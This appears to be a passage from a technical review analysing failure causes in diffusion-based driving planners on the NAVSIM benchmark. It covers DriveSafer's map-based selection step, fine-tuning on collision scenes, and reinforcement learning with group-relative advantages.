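A generative planner samples its plan at random, so some failures could come from an unlucky sample. In *GuideFlow*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that the randomness and high variance of sampling make it hard to guarantee that plans meet safety constraints. Sural and Rajkumar also give randomness as a reason for adding safety checks after training. Neither paper measures how many failures randomness causes.

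A simple way to test whether noise causes a failure is to run the planner ten times in each scene, with different noise each time. If the planner fails every time, the failure has some other cause. Since DiffusionDrive adds only a little noise to its anchors, many of its failures may well recur from run to run.

*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) takes 16 candidates per scene from a diffusion planner and compares choosing by a learned ranking with choosing at random. Ranking the finished candidates raised the PDMS by 1.39 points for ReCogDrive-IL and by 0.53 for HDP. The ranking is imperfect, so always picking the best candidate would gain at least this much. These planners therefore lose some points when a candidate is drawn at random, but the gain in average score doesn't show how many zero scores the ranking removed.

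DiffusionDrive ranks its twenty paths by how closely each is likely to match a human driver's. A path that clips the kerb can therefore rank above a safe one if its anchor looks more typical for the scene.

One could measure how often a planner proposes a passable path but selects a failing one by scoring all twenty paths in each of the 653 failed scenes and counting the scenes where at least one path passes. Sural and Rajkumar do not report that count, although their method includes the second- and third-ranked paths among its alternatives. Rao and colleagues state that learned scorers sometimes select a zero-scoring plan when a better one is available. On average, their search found non-zero-scoring plans for 51.35% of the scenes where the original planners scored zero. Because the search creates new paths, this result shows that a passable path often existed nearby, but not that the planner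 had already proposed it.

A different result from Rao and colleagues points more directly to poor selection as a cause of failure. When they enlarged the pool of candidate plans for six planners, the best plan in the pool improved, but the plan that a single scorer selected got worse.

### The loss corrects one step, and the car follows them all

The flow-matching loss corrects the velocity only at points on straight lines between noise and human paths. When the planner generates a path, each step after the first starts from the point the previous step produced. If one step is slightly wrong, the next starts from a point where the network may have had less training.

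A standard bound shows how far this can go. Suppose the learned velocity is wrong by at most $\delta$ everywhere, and the ideal velocity changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the plan. Let $x_1$ be the plan that the ideal velocity would produce and $\tilde x_1$ the one that the learned velocity produces from the same noise. With very small steps,

$$\|\tilde x_1-x_1\|\le \delta\,\frac{\exp(L)-1}{L}$$

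At $L=3$ the factor is 6.4, so a velocity error equivalent to 5 cm could grow to 32 cm in the finished plan. This is a worst case, and in practice many of the errors cancel. The danger is greatest where $L$ is large, which tends to be near where plans split between two options, such as waiting behind a van and passing it.

Taking too few steps adds error even when the network is perfect. In the van example, two steps ended at 2.75 m instead of 3 m. Liu and colleagues' flow-matching planner scored 27.1 on navhard with 100 steps, 25.5 with 50, 23.3 with 25 and 21.9 with 10. DiffusionDrive is much less sensitive to step count. Going from one step to two raised its navtest score by only 0.2 points, so coarse steps probably explain few of its failures.

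Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their planner by running all five of its steps and comparing the finished plan with a safe human path. When they removed that comparison, at-fault collisions on navtest rose from 123 to 163. This is the best available evidence that training on the finished plan matters. However, the removed term also had the largest weight in the loss for dangerous scenes, so some of the increase may come from a weaker training signal.

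### The planner sees the other car but may not foresee its path

Collisions with road users account for nearly all of DiffusionDrive's other 205 zeros. Sural and Rajkumar observe that the model locates other road users only at the current moment and is not trained to forecast their motion. That observation alone does not show that this design causes the collisions.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) finds that failure to detect the other road user does not explain most collisions. It tests unmodified DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that stages dangerous encounters, and counts a road user as detected if the planner detected it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. The planner had detected the other road user in 95.9% of the episodes that ended in a collision. This share was 97.8% with a 30% threshold and still 89.3%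 with a 70% threshold. The result for a second planner, SparseDrive, was similar, at 95.8%.

The planners mostly handled stationary obstacles well, but in frontal encounters they crashed more often than they avoided the other vehicle. Encounters from the side ended in a collision half the time, even though detection was best in those cases. Poor forecasting could explain this pattern, since a parked car requires no forecast. Poor reactions to accurate forecasts could also explain it, and the study does not separate the two.

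A crude forecast of how other road users will move does not seem to be enough to prevent collisions. In *GuidedWAM*, Su, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) steered three trained planners on navhard, and they report that a term for keeping clear of other road users did not prevent the collisions there. The term assumed that every road user would hold a constant velocity.

NAVSIM complicates this explanation too, because the traffic on navtest does not react to the simulated car. If that car pulls out earlier than the human driver did, another driver who would have braked in reality keeps coming, so a planner could predict the braking correctly and still score zero.

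### Starting where no human driver has been

Recordings of normal driving contain few examples of a car that has drifted towards a kerb and needs to recover. *Mimir* (2025) describes the navtest scenes as similar in distribution to the training data, so that test set rarely checks for this. Navhard does, because its synthetic second stage starts the planner from shifted positions. Drivable-area compliance falls sharply there:

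| Planner | Real scenes (%) | Synthetic scenes (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, first reproduction | 86.0 | 72.8 | 13.2 |
| DiffusionDrive, second reproduction | 79.7 | 72.2 | 7.5 |
| DriveLaW | 88.4 | 67.4 | 21.0 |
| DriveWAM | 92.7 | 76.4 | 16.3 |
| SimWAM | 92.4 | 78.5 | 13.9 |
| PDM-Closed, given the true map | 98.8 | 90.6 | 8.2 |

The first DiffusionDrive row and the PDM-Closed row come from *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025). The second DiffusionDrive row comes from Liu and colleagues. Su and colleagues ran the other three planners, which combine planning with video prediction.

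The DiffusionDrive rows differ because the original model cannot run on this test. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the model needs LiDAR, which NAVSIM v2 lacks. Tian and colleagues removed the LiDAR input, enlarged the camera images to 2048 by 512 pixels and retrained the model from scratch. Liu and colleagues describe their figures as a reproduction from the official code or an official checkpoint. The two rows therefore almost certainly come from different networks.

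The test sets may also differ. Tian and colleagues describe navhard as having 244 real and 4,164 synthetic scenes, while Cao and colleagues and Su and colleagues give 450 and 5,462. *MindDrive* (2025) lists yet another compliance figure for DiffusionDrive on the real scenes, 84.0.

The two reproductions have nearly the same results on the synthetic scenes but differ by 6.3 points on the real ones, so the estimated effect of the shifted start is almost twice as large in one as in the other. In both, the planner ends up off the road in more than a quarter of the synthetic scenes, after the benchmark's weighting.

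Unfamiliar views cannot explain the whole drop. PDM-Closed still loses 8.2 points, even though it uses the true map and no camera images. A car that starts two metres to one side has less room, whichever planner it uses. The choice of scenes also matters, even without a shift. The DiffusionDrive model that Tian and colleagues retrained left the road in 4.5% of navtest scenes and 14.0% of navhard's real scenes.

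Tian and colleagues added training scenes that start from unfamiliar positions, which should help if such positions are the main problem. They rendered the scenes from the navtrain recordings, with starting points up to 2 m to the side and up to 20 m along the road, and supplied a path from a substitute expert for each. On navhard's synthetic scenes, the extra data improved DiffusionDrive's average collision score from 80.1 to 86.4 and its average driving-direction score from 84.4 to 92.9. Drivable-area compliance did not improve, going from 72.8 to 72.1.

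The score of Latent TransFuser, the single-path planner, also fell, from 69.0 to 66.9. A third planner, GTRS-Dense, improved from 88.6 to 92.7 with the same image network. It scores a fixed set of paths, and its training includes predicting the benchmark's sub-scores for them. GTRS-Dense differs from the other two in more than its training signal, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Outside the synthetic scenes, the extra data helped the two planners that only copy paths. DiffusionDrive's compliance rose from 86.0 to 88.7 on navhard's real scenes and from 95.5 to 97.1 on navtest, and Latent TransFuser also improved on both. More examples of staying on the road can reduce road departures even when the loss has no term for the kerb, but they did not help these two planners from the shifted starting positions.

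## How did DriveSafer nearly halve the failures, and what did it rely on?

DriveSafer is a modified version of DiffusionDrive that Sural and Rajkumar released in May 2026. On navtest, it cut the number of scenes scored zero by 48%, from 653 to 340. Sural and Rajkumar retrained the planner with extra safety terms in its loss and a small new layer that predicts where other road users will go. They also added a final step that compares the planner's top-ranked path with a few alternatives and outputs the safest. That step uses the same underlying map that the benchmark uses to grade the plans, and most of the improvement probably depends on it.

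### The added training losses

DriveSafer keeps DiffusionDrive's original loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{base}}$, and adds three terms, each with its own weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{base}}+\lambda_{\text{DAC}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{DAC}}+\lambda_{\text{Col}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{Col}}+\lambda_{\text{Comf}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{Comf}}$$

For one scene with $T$ predicted positions $\hat p_t$ (eight in NAVSIM), the off-road term is

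$$\mathcal L_{\text{DAC}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-M(\hat p_t)\big)$$

Here $M$ is a mask drawn from the map, equal to 1 on the drivable surface and 0 elsewhere. The term equals the share of predicted points that lie off the road, so a plan with three of its eight points off the road gets 0.375.

The collision term penalizes closeness to other road users:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Col}}=\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal N|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n\in\mathcal N}\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{col}}-\|\hat p_t-a_{t,n}\|\big)$$

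$\mathcal N$ is the set of road users in the scene and $a_{t,n}$ is the recorded position of road user $n$ at time $t$. Each road user closer than the threshold $d_{\text{col}}$ adds the difference between the threshold and their distance, while those further away add nothing.

The comfort term penalizes jerk above a threshold $j_{\text{th}}$, with the jerk estimated from four successive points:

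$$\mathcal L_{\text{Comf}}=\frac{1}{T-3}\sum_{t=1}^{T-3}\max\big(0,\|j_t\|-j_{\text{th}}\big),\qquad j_t=\frac{\hat p_{t+3}-3\hat p_{t+2}+3\hat p_{t+1}-\hat p_t}{\Delta t^3}$$

This last term could not raise the benchmark score, because DiffusionDrive already scores 100 for comfort. It may still have usefully restrained the other two terms. A loss that pushes single points away from kerbs and cars can leave a kink in the path. Because the points are half a second apart, moving one middle point by 10 cm changes the estimated jerk by up to 2.4 m/s³.

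Sural and Rajkumar give no values for the three weights or the two thresholds. Their formulas also include only one path per scene, while DiffusionDrive produces twenty. If that path is the one closest to the human's, the new terms mostly correct paths that were already close to a safe one, and the other nineteen get no more supervision than before.

### A mask has no slope

Training adjusts the network in whichever direction lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if a predicted point moved slightly. For the off-road term, the slope is zero almost everywhere. If a point 60 cm beyond the kerb moves 10 cm back towards the road, it is still off the road, so the mask still returns 0 and the loss stays the same. Exactly at the edge, the mask jumps from one value to the other, so the slope is undefined. If Sural and Rajkumar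 used the mask exactly as written, the off-road term had no effect on training.

The usual remedy is to smooth the mask. Interpolating between neighbouring half-metre pixels makes the mask fall from 1 to 0 over half a metre, so a point inside that strip is pushed towards the road. The point 60 cm out still isn't, but blurring the mask widens the strip.

Let $s(p)$ be the signed distance from a point $p$ to the road edge, positive off the road and negative on it. The penalty $\max(0,s(\hat p_t))$ shrinks steadily as an off-road point moves back toward the road, however far out it started. Leng and colleagues describe an earlier planner, FeaXDrive, that applies signed-distance guidance at the corners of the vehicle's body.

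Sural and Rajkumar do not mention smoothing. They may well have used it, since common software for looking up values in a grid interpolates by default. But the strength of the off-road term depends heavily on smoothing, so a reader cannot tell whether the term was strong, weak or absent.

### Points instead of a body

Smoothing would also not fix the mismatch between the loss, which tests only the predicted point, and the benchmark, which tests the whole car. For example, if the 2.30 m wide minivan from Leng and colleagues' tests is driving parallel to a kerb, its side reaches the kerb when the reference point is still 1.15 m away. If the point is closer than that but has not reached the kerb, the plan gets a failing score of zero on the benchmark, but the off-road loss is also zero, so the plan is not penalised in training.

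A mask narrowed by half the car's width would close most of this gap on a straight road, but Sural and Rajkumar do not describe using one. It would not be enough in turns. None of the three terms uses the predicted heading, so none directly corrects the heading errors that swing a front corner over the kerb. The eight points are also 5 m apart at 36 km/h, and a corner can clip a traffic island between two of them.

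The collision term has a similar weakness, because it treats the car and everyone around it as points and applies one distance threshold to all of them. The minivan's front bumper is 4.05 m ahead of its rear axle. If it drives up behind a stationary car 5 m long, the bumpers touch when the axle is still 6.55 m from the other car's centre. The threshold would have to exceed 6.55 m to penalize this plan before contact, but it would then also penalize ordinary traffic, since a car in the next lane passes at a distance of about 3.5 m. A threshold of 3 m would allow passing without a penalty, but the minivan could then drive more than three metres into the car ahead before the loss penalized the plan.

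Dividing by $|\mathcal N|$ also means that, in a scene with forty road users, the one pedestrian in the car's path gets a fortieth of the weight they would get if they were the only road user.

### Choosing the safest of a few alternatives

After generating its paths, DriveSafer makes altered copies of the one with the highest confidence, with 5% changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre, and adds the planner's second- and third-ranked paths. It then scores the candidates with safety metrics, using the map and its own forecasts of the other road users, and outputs the safest. DriveSafer computes this ranking rather than learning it from data, as other planners do. Sural and Rajkumar do not give the number of candidates, the formula for the score or the rule for ties.

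The small changes work because the effect of a change in direction grows with distance, which is also why errors in direction are dangerous. Over 100 m, a 0.6-degree change shifts the endpoint by about a metre. Small shifts are enough to fix the typical kerb failure. If a front corner crosses the edge by 10 cm, a copy of the path 30 cm further in will pass.

Small changes help much less with collisions. Suppose a plan at 36 km/h would hit a pedestrian crossing 25 m ahead. The car arrives after 2.50 seconds, or after 2.63 seconds if it drives 5% slower. In the extra time, a person walking at normal speed covers about 18 cm. Avoiding the collision requires braking, and the altered copies brake only if the original plan did.

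In one of the five repaired scenes that Sural and Rajkumar show, DriveSafer stops early for crossing pedestrians. That stop must have come from a lower-ranked path or from the retrained network, unless the original plan would have reached the pedestrians only in its last metre or two. The repairs to their two examples of plans that went in the wrong direction must also have come from one of those two sources, since a 5% change cannot turn a straight path into a right turn.

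DriveSafer is also limited by its forecasts of where other road users will go. The training loss uses their recorded future positions, which a planner on the road does not have, so Sural and Rajkumar added an adapter layer to predict them. They do not report how accurate its predictions are.

### Nearly all of the gain is at the road edge

| navtest result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
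| Scenes scored zero | 653 | 340 |
| Scenes where the car leaves the road | 448 | 154 |
| Other scenes scored zero | 205 | 186 |
| PDMS | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Average score of the scenes above zero | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Time to collision | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Ego progress | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Comfort | 100 | 100 |

The third and fifth rows follow from the published figures. The division that gave 93.1 for DiffusionDrive gives, for DriveSafer,

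$$ \frac{90.3}{1-340/12{,}146}=92.9$$

DriveSafer's whole improvement over DiffusionDrive comes from having fewer zeros. Turning 313 zeros into typical scores would add 2.4 points to the average, and the actual gain was 2.2. DriveSafer therefore does not drive better than DiffusionDrive in the scenes it passes.

The small difference could mean that the rescued scenes are only moderately good. If the scenes that DiffusionDrive passed kept their old scores, the 313 rescued ones average about 85, though rounding in the published averages could move this figure by about 4 points either way. Alternatively, the modification may have slightly lowered scores in ordinary scenes.

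Sural and Rajkumar also point to the increase in ego progress. If 313 scenes went from no progress to 85% of the possible distance, they alone would account for the full 2.2 points, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model drives faster in general.

Road departures fell by 294, or 66%, which accounts for 94% of the reduction in zeros. The other failures, nearly all of them collisions with road users, fell by only 19, or 9%. Some of the 154 remaining road departures may also include collisions, so 19 is not an exact count of the collisions avoided. But the collision score also improved only slightly. It rose by 0.1 point, equivalent to about 12 scenes, and rounding alone could account for most of that.

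DriveSafer's collision loss, new forecasting layer and final check against the forecasts together hardly changed the number of collisions. Sural and Rajkumar describe the forecasting layer as a response to DiffusionDrive's many collision failures, so measured against that aim, this part of the design achieved little on navtest.

### Which part did the work?

Sural and Rajkumar report results for only the original planner and the full DriveSafer system, which adds new training losses and a map-based final selection. They attribute the gains in road compliance and progress to the selection and add that the losses helped as well, but no published number separates the two effects. An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time to measure what it contributes, would also have to test at least the planner with only the new losses and the planner with only the final selection.

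The results suggest that the improvement came from the selection step rather than the training losses. In training, both safety losses used exact data on the road edge and the recorded motion of every road user. At test time, DriveSafer had exact data only on the road edge and had to forecast how other road users would move. If the training losses were responsible, we might expect both kinds of failure to fall, but only failures involving the road edge fell substantially.

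This isn't proof, because road departures may be easier to fix. Many need only a small sideways shift, while avoiding a collision often means changing the timing or stopping. Any adequate loss could then produce the same pattern. Running the original DiffusionDrive with the selection step and no retraining would mostly settle the question and would take little compute.

The number of failures that DriveSafer introduced is also unknown, and could be anything from 0 to 340 given the published totals. The final check is unlikely to replace a good plan with one that leaves the road if it tests what the benchmark tests and keeps the original plan among the candidates. But it could replace a safe plan with one that looks safer only because a forecast was wrong. Retraining could introduce failures of any kind.

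The results also come from a single comparison, without repeated training runs. The three Transfuser runs in *NAVSIM* give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points in the average score. If DiffusionDrive and DriveSafer varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of $0.56\sqrt2=0.79$ points, and a gain of 2.2 would be 2.8 times that. The drop of 294 in road departures is also larger than the biggest gap between Transfuser's three runs, about 200 scenes, so that improvement is probably real. But DriveSafer's gain in collision score is only a third of the spread among the same three runs, which ranged from 97.7 to 98.0.

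### A planner that holds the answer sheet

NAVSIM's rules bar planners from using the detailed map. Dauner and colleagues write that the benchmark uses it only to run the simulation and compute the scores, and that it is "not accessible to the driving agents". DriveSafer, however, reads the underlying map at test time. Sural and Rajkumar disclose this, but their results table lists DriveSafer's input as camera and LiDAR, the same as DiffusionDrive's, and ranks it among planners that had no other input.

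A sensor-only planner has to work out from images and laser points where the road ends. DriveSafer can check each candidate against the map and discard those that leave the road. Its drivable-area score therefore depends largely on whether at least one candidate stays on the road, and much less on whether the network recognized the edge.

The candidates need not even be good. If each of $K$ alternatives has an independent chance $p$ of staying on the road, the chance that at least one does is

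$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With ten alternatives and $p=10\%$, this is 65%, almost exactly DriveSafer's reduction in road departures. Real alternatives are not independent, because they are mostly copies of one path, and Sural and Rajkumar do not publish the pass rates. But the example shows that a perfect check can often find an acceptable alternative even when each one has only a small chance of passing.

A map shared with the grader hides errors in the car's recorded position, which *NAVSIM* warns of, as well as wrongly drawn lines. Suppose the recorded position is 20 cm too far to the left. The map then puts the kerb 20 cm away from where the cameras show it. A planner that correctly judges the kerb from the images may get a zero. DriveSafer follows the map and passes, although its plan might have been the worse of the two on the real street.

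PDM-Closed is a fairer comparison for road compliance, since it is also given the map. It leaves the road in about 24 navtest scenes, compared with 154 for DriveSafer. In some of those 154, there may have been no candidate that stayed on the road. In others, the check may have tested points while the benchmark tested the car's corners. DriveSafer has the higher average score, 90.3 against 89.1, even though PDM-Closed is also given the true traffic.

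Sural and Rajkumar claim that DriveSafer outperforms the existing state of the art, but its score of 90.3, achieved with a map, is not clearly a record. The best competitor in their table is WoTE, a sensor-based planner, with 88.3, and they list Hydra-MDP at 86.5. The challenge-winning version of Hydra-MDP scored 91.3 on NAVSIM's leaderboard using only sensor data. The leaderboard uses a slightly revised progress score, so the 91.3 and 90.3 are not strictly comparable.

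An engineer who has an accurate map should use it in an actual car, and a last check against the road edge is an obvious precaution. But the comparison with DiffusionDrive is unfair, because part of the advantage credited to DriveSafer's method came from the map, and DiffusionDrive would also have had that advantage with the same map.

### Does a real car know where it is on the map?

A map helps only if the car knows its position on it. Navtest provides that position, but on the road the car has to estimate it. Sural and Rajkumar assume the estimate is accurate to less than a lane's width and call this assumption reasonable for many modern self-driving cars. They add that visual methods can reach that accuracy reliably over time even when satellite positioning fails, and cite two systems as evidence.

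One is their own *BEVMAPMATCH* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), which matches camera and LiDAR data against a map 500 m square, with no satellite signal and no knowledge of the car's heading. It placed the car within 1 m of its true position in 39.8% of cases and within 2 m in 54.0%. The 1 m rate fell to 26.1% at night and 30.9% in rain. Accumulating data over time made little difference to that rate, which was 38.5% with one frame, 39.8% with four and 39.6% with eight.

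The other system, *MapLocNet* (2024), starts from a simulated satellite positioning error of up to 30 m in each direction and 30 degrees in heading. Using six cameras, it located the vehicle to within 1 m in 20.1% of cases. Its sideways error, which matters most for kerbs, was under 1 m in 48.7% of cases.

These numbers do not show reliable sub-lane accuracy. They are also a harsh test of the assumption, because both systems try to recover a car's position after it has been lost. A car in normal operation knows where it was a moment ago and only has to keep track. Sural and Rajkumar note in *BEVMAPMATCH* that matching laser scans against dense 3D maps can be very accurate, although such maps are expensive to build and maintain. The assumption may therefore hold for a well-equipped car on well-mapped streets, but the two systems cited for it are weak support.

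"Sub-lane" is also a loose standard for checking a kerb. According to *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a car on a local street can tolerate a sideways error of 0.89 m, with 95% of errors below 0.36 m, if it only needs to know which lane it is in. If it needs to keep its body inside the lane, it can tolerate only 0.21 m, with 95% below 0.08 m. These limits assume that the map and the positioning each use half of the allowed error. Reid (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derives a similar sideways limit of 0.29 m for local streets, with 95% of errors below 0.10 m, and a heading limit of half a degree.

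The two standards imply very different risks of crossing the kerb. Suppose a plan passes the final check with 10 cm of clearance from the kerb on the map, and the sideways position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the car crosses the kerb is $\Phi(-10\text{ cm}/\sigma)$. If 95% of errors are below 36 cm, which is good enough to identify the lane, then $\sigma$ is about 18 cm and the chance is 29%. If 95% are below 8 cm, the chance is 0.7%.

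*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) criticizes a framework with requirements like these, which allows one lane departure in 100 million hours, as far too restrictive for real-world use. It objects that the framework makes strong assumptions about planning and control errors and derives the limits from road geometry alone. A car can also compensate for a poor position estimate by requiring a wider margin. For example, the check might reject any plan that comes within 50 cm of the mapped edge. That would leave fewer acceptable plans on narrow streets, and Sural and Rajkumar do not test this approach.

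Two experiments would show how much DriveSafer depends on a perfect map. One would shift the map sideways by a random 10 or 30 cm before the final check, leave the benchmark's map unchanged, and count how many of the 294 avoided road departures come back. The other would replace the map with the planner's own estimate of the road. DiffusionDrive already learns features for map segmentation, and Dauner and colleagues trained its predecessor Transfuser to mark the drivable area up to 32 m ahead. A four-second plan at 36 km/h covers 40 m, so the estimate would have to reach further. Sural and Rajkumar report neither experiment. Their paper links to no code and omits weights, thresholds and the scoring formula, so anyone else running these tests would have to guess at parts of the system.

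## Can a planner be trained out of its own failures?

DriveSafer applied its safety losses to every training scene, although DiffusionDrive already drives most of them well. Other projects concentrate on the scenes where the planner fails. Engineers usually run the trained planner on its own training scenes, score the plans with the benchmark's simulator and collect the scenes with bad plans. They then find a better plan for each of these scenes and retrain the planner on them, with some safeguard to keep its behaviour steady everywhere else. They need the simulator's map and recorded traffic only during training, so the finished planner, unlike DriveSafer, drives from its sensors alone.

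### Failures are scarce in familiar scenes

Training a planner on its own failures has a built-in difficulty, because the planner fails less often in scenes it has already trained on. Leng and colleagues' original planner caused at-fault collisions in 382 of its 85,109 training scenes (0.45%), compared with 181 of 12,146 scenes in navtest (1.5%). The test scenes are probably not much harder, since the planner also caused at least 231 collisions in 18,179 validation scenes (1.3%), which it had not trained on either.

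The planner had trained on each scene a hundred times, so it had learned acceptable plans for many scenes it would otherwise have failed. Searching those scenes finds only the failures that remain after training, perhaps a third as many as the same number of new scenes would yield. Engineers could instead keep some recordings out of the first round of training and search those for failures, but the first training set would then be smaller.

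### Fine-tuning on 369 collisions

Leng and colleagues discarded 13 of the 382 collision scenes because the human's path failed their checks. The path had to pass all the safety sub-scores, touch nothing and cover at least half the distance of the planner's path. They sorted the remaining training scenes into four groups and sampled from them in fixed proportions. The last column of the table is calculated from their 4,000 training updates of 32 scenes each.

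| Original planner's result | Scenes | Share of the pool | Share in training | Average uses per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 369 | 0.4% | 25% | 87 |
| Near-collision (time-to-collision failure without contact) | 1,753 | 2.1% | 15% | 11 |
| Safe, but tight | 8,673 | 10.5% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Safe | 71,883 | 86.9% | 35% | 0.6 |

This rebalancing puts eight collision scenes in every update, whereas about one update in seven would contain one without it. A scene is "tight" if the plan passed within half a metre of an obstacle or would have failed with the larger vehicle outline.

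In the collision and near-collision scenes, the planner learns from the human's path. It runs all five of its generation steps, as it would on the road, and the loss compares the result with that path:

$$\ell_{\text{risk}}=\ell_{\text{final}}+0.5\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+0.1\,\ell_{\text{FM}}$$

The loss has three terms. The first measures the error of the finished plan, the second measures the error of the clean estimates made while generating it, with more weight on later steps, and the third is the ordinary flow-matching loss. In the first two terms, a sideways error of 10 cm counts as much as a lengthwise error of 1 m. This eases one weakness of plain imitation, but the loss still penalises errors towards the kerb and away from it equally.

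In the safe scenes, the target is the original planner's own plan. A frozen copy of that planner generates a plan from the same noise, and the loss penalizes any difference:

$$\ell_{\text{keep}}=\ell_{\text{final,ref}}+0.25\,\ell_{\text{state}}+0.1\,\ell_{\text{velocity}}$$

These terms compare the two finished plans, the intermediate states after each of the first four steps, and the predicted velocities. Both planners use the same noise because otherwise the frozen copy might pass a parked van while the new planner waits behind it, and the loss would penalize a good plan.

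This fine-tuning lowered at-fault collisions on navtest from 181 to 136. The complete system, FeaXDrive2, adds two parts. The first is a module that looks up camera features at points 1.5 m out from the sides of the car's body, and moves those points at each step as the clean estimate changes. Fine-tuning with this module lowered collisions to 123. The second, a further stage that also adapts the vision-language model that interprets the scene, lowered them to 115. The initial fine-tuning accounts for 45 of the 66 collisions avoided.

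The first of these gains is the most secure. Leng and colleagues used a single random seed, and retraining alone could shift the count by 8 or 13. In one check that needed no retraining, they switched off the look-up's visual output in the trained planner, and collisions rose from 123 to 133. This shows that the planner uses the information, though any network may do worse without a part it was trained with.

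### Fewer collisions, or fewer new ones?

The frozen copy restrains the planner, which has a drawback. Leng and colleagues weakened this restraint by removing the comparisons of intermediate states and finished plans, leaving only the velocity term. They also counted introduced collisions, so the number of rescued scenes can be calculated from their totals as 181 plus the introduced collisions minus the remaining collisions.

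| Version | Collisions | Introduced | Rescued | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 181 | | | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuned, full restraint | 123 | 3 | 61 | 88.6 |
| Fine-tuned, weaker restraint | 113 | 26 | 94 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuned, no comparison of the finished plan with the human's | 163 | 3 | 21 | 87.3 |

The version with weaker restraint has a better average score and fewer total collisions than the version with full restraint. But it collides in 26 scenes where the original planner did not, compared with 3 for the fully restrained version. Full restraint prevented 23 new collisions but fixed 33 fewer of the original planner's collisions.

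The difference of 10 in the totals is weak evidence. The two versions must have different outcomes in at least 56 scenes (33 rescues and 23 introduced collisions), so the difference has a standard error of at least 7.5. The contrast between 26 and 3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Which version is better depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a planner from scratch has no reason to care whether a collision is new, and might reasonably take the version with 113 collisions. Someone updating a planner already on the road has a record of where the old one was safe, and wants that record to remain valid. Of the scenes where the old planner had no collision, one in 460 had a collision under weaker restraint and one in 4,000 under full restraint. Leng and colleagues chose full restraint. They do not report how many new road departures were introduced, so the restraint may have worked less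 well at preventing those.

### The road departures that nobody trained on

The version with 123 collisions still leaves the road in 499 navtest scenes. Switching off its camera look-up changes the number of collisions but not the number of road departures. The final system's average drivable-area compliance of 96.1 corresponds to about 470 departures, four times its number of collisions.

The choice of training scenes may explain much of this. Leng and colleagues excluded 2,357 scenes in which the original planner had failed in some way other than a collision or near-collision. By their definitions, the car must have left the road and done nothing else wrong in nearly all of these scenes. There were six times as many of them as collision scenes. Because the fine-tuning left them out, its results are weak evidence on whether this kind of training can reduce road departures. Adding the excluded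 scenes, with the human's path as the target, would be a simple experiment.

### Correcting a plan as little as possible

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of failure by running their planner on the training scenes and keeping every plan that scored zero on the collision metric or left the road. The planner is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that writes out its plan piece by piece.

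Each failed plan gets a diagnosis and a correction. Sun and colleagues take the diagnosis from the simulator. Some earlier projects instead asked a large language model to explain what went wrong, and such explanations can be mistaken about the time or the cause. For a collision, the simulator's diagnosis includes the time, the type of object and its position in the camera image. For a road departure, it includes the time and the side. They discard a case if they cannot locate the object in the current image, since the planner would otherwise learn to report objects that aren't visible in the image.

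The correction comes from a bank of human paths, recorded in many scenes and grouped by shape. The program starts with the group that the failed plan resembles and tries its paths, closest first, by simulating each one in the scene where the plan failed. The first path that passes the checks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision becomes the target. If none passes, the program tries the next group, and it drops the case if it finds nothing within its search limit.

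This check makes the corrections reliable only by the benchmark's rules. If a kerb is drawn wrongly, the diagnosis and the correction will also be wrong. The search also favours paths that barely pass, because it looks for the smallest change. A path that clears the kerb by 5 cm is a poor target for a planner with an error of 15 cm.

The planner then trains on 32,650 such cases. Given the scene and the failed plan, it must produce the diagnosis and then the corrected path. On the road, it outputs a plan directly, without the diagnosis or correction step. All the versions below start from the same planner, and the last three use the same failures.

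| Training on failures | NC | DAC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 87.7 |
| Human's path, with diagnosis | 98.6 | 96.1 | 88.2 |
| Nearest safe path, no diagnosis | 98.5 | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| Nearest safe path, with diagnosis | 98.7 | 96.4 | 88.6 |

The nearest safe paths work slightly better as targets even though they score slightly lower than the human's paths (95.4 against 95.8 on average). This fits the idea that a small correction disturbs the rest of the planner's behaviour less. But the differences are a few tenths of a point, and nobody has measured how much RefineDrive's results vary randomly between training runs. This variation differs greatly between planners. Three runs of Transfuser spread over more than a point, while *CLOVER* (2026), a planner that generates and ranks candidates, varied by less than 0.02 over three seeds.

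Even at face value, the effect on safety is modest, with road departures on navtest falling from about 510 to about 440. The reinforcement learning stage that follows contributes more to RefineDrive's published score of 91.7.

### Learning from the score itself

Reinforcement learning needs no target path. The planner tries several plans, the simulator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Because this method never differentiates the score, it also avoids the problem with DriveSafer's off-road loss, whose mask has no gradient.

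*ReCogDrive* (2025) applies this to a diffusion planner. In each training scene the planner generates $G$ plans, and the reward $r_i$ of plan $i$ is its PDMS in the NAVSIM simulator. What counts is how a plan compares with the others from the same scene, its *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This comparison within a group comes from a method for training language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). To use it, the planner needs a probability for each plan. In each of the $T$ denoising steps from noise $x_T$ to plan $x_0$, the network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ and the sampler adds a little noise of size $\sigma_t$, so the probability of the step is Gaussian:

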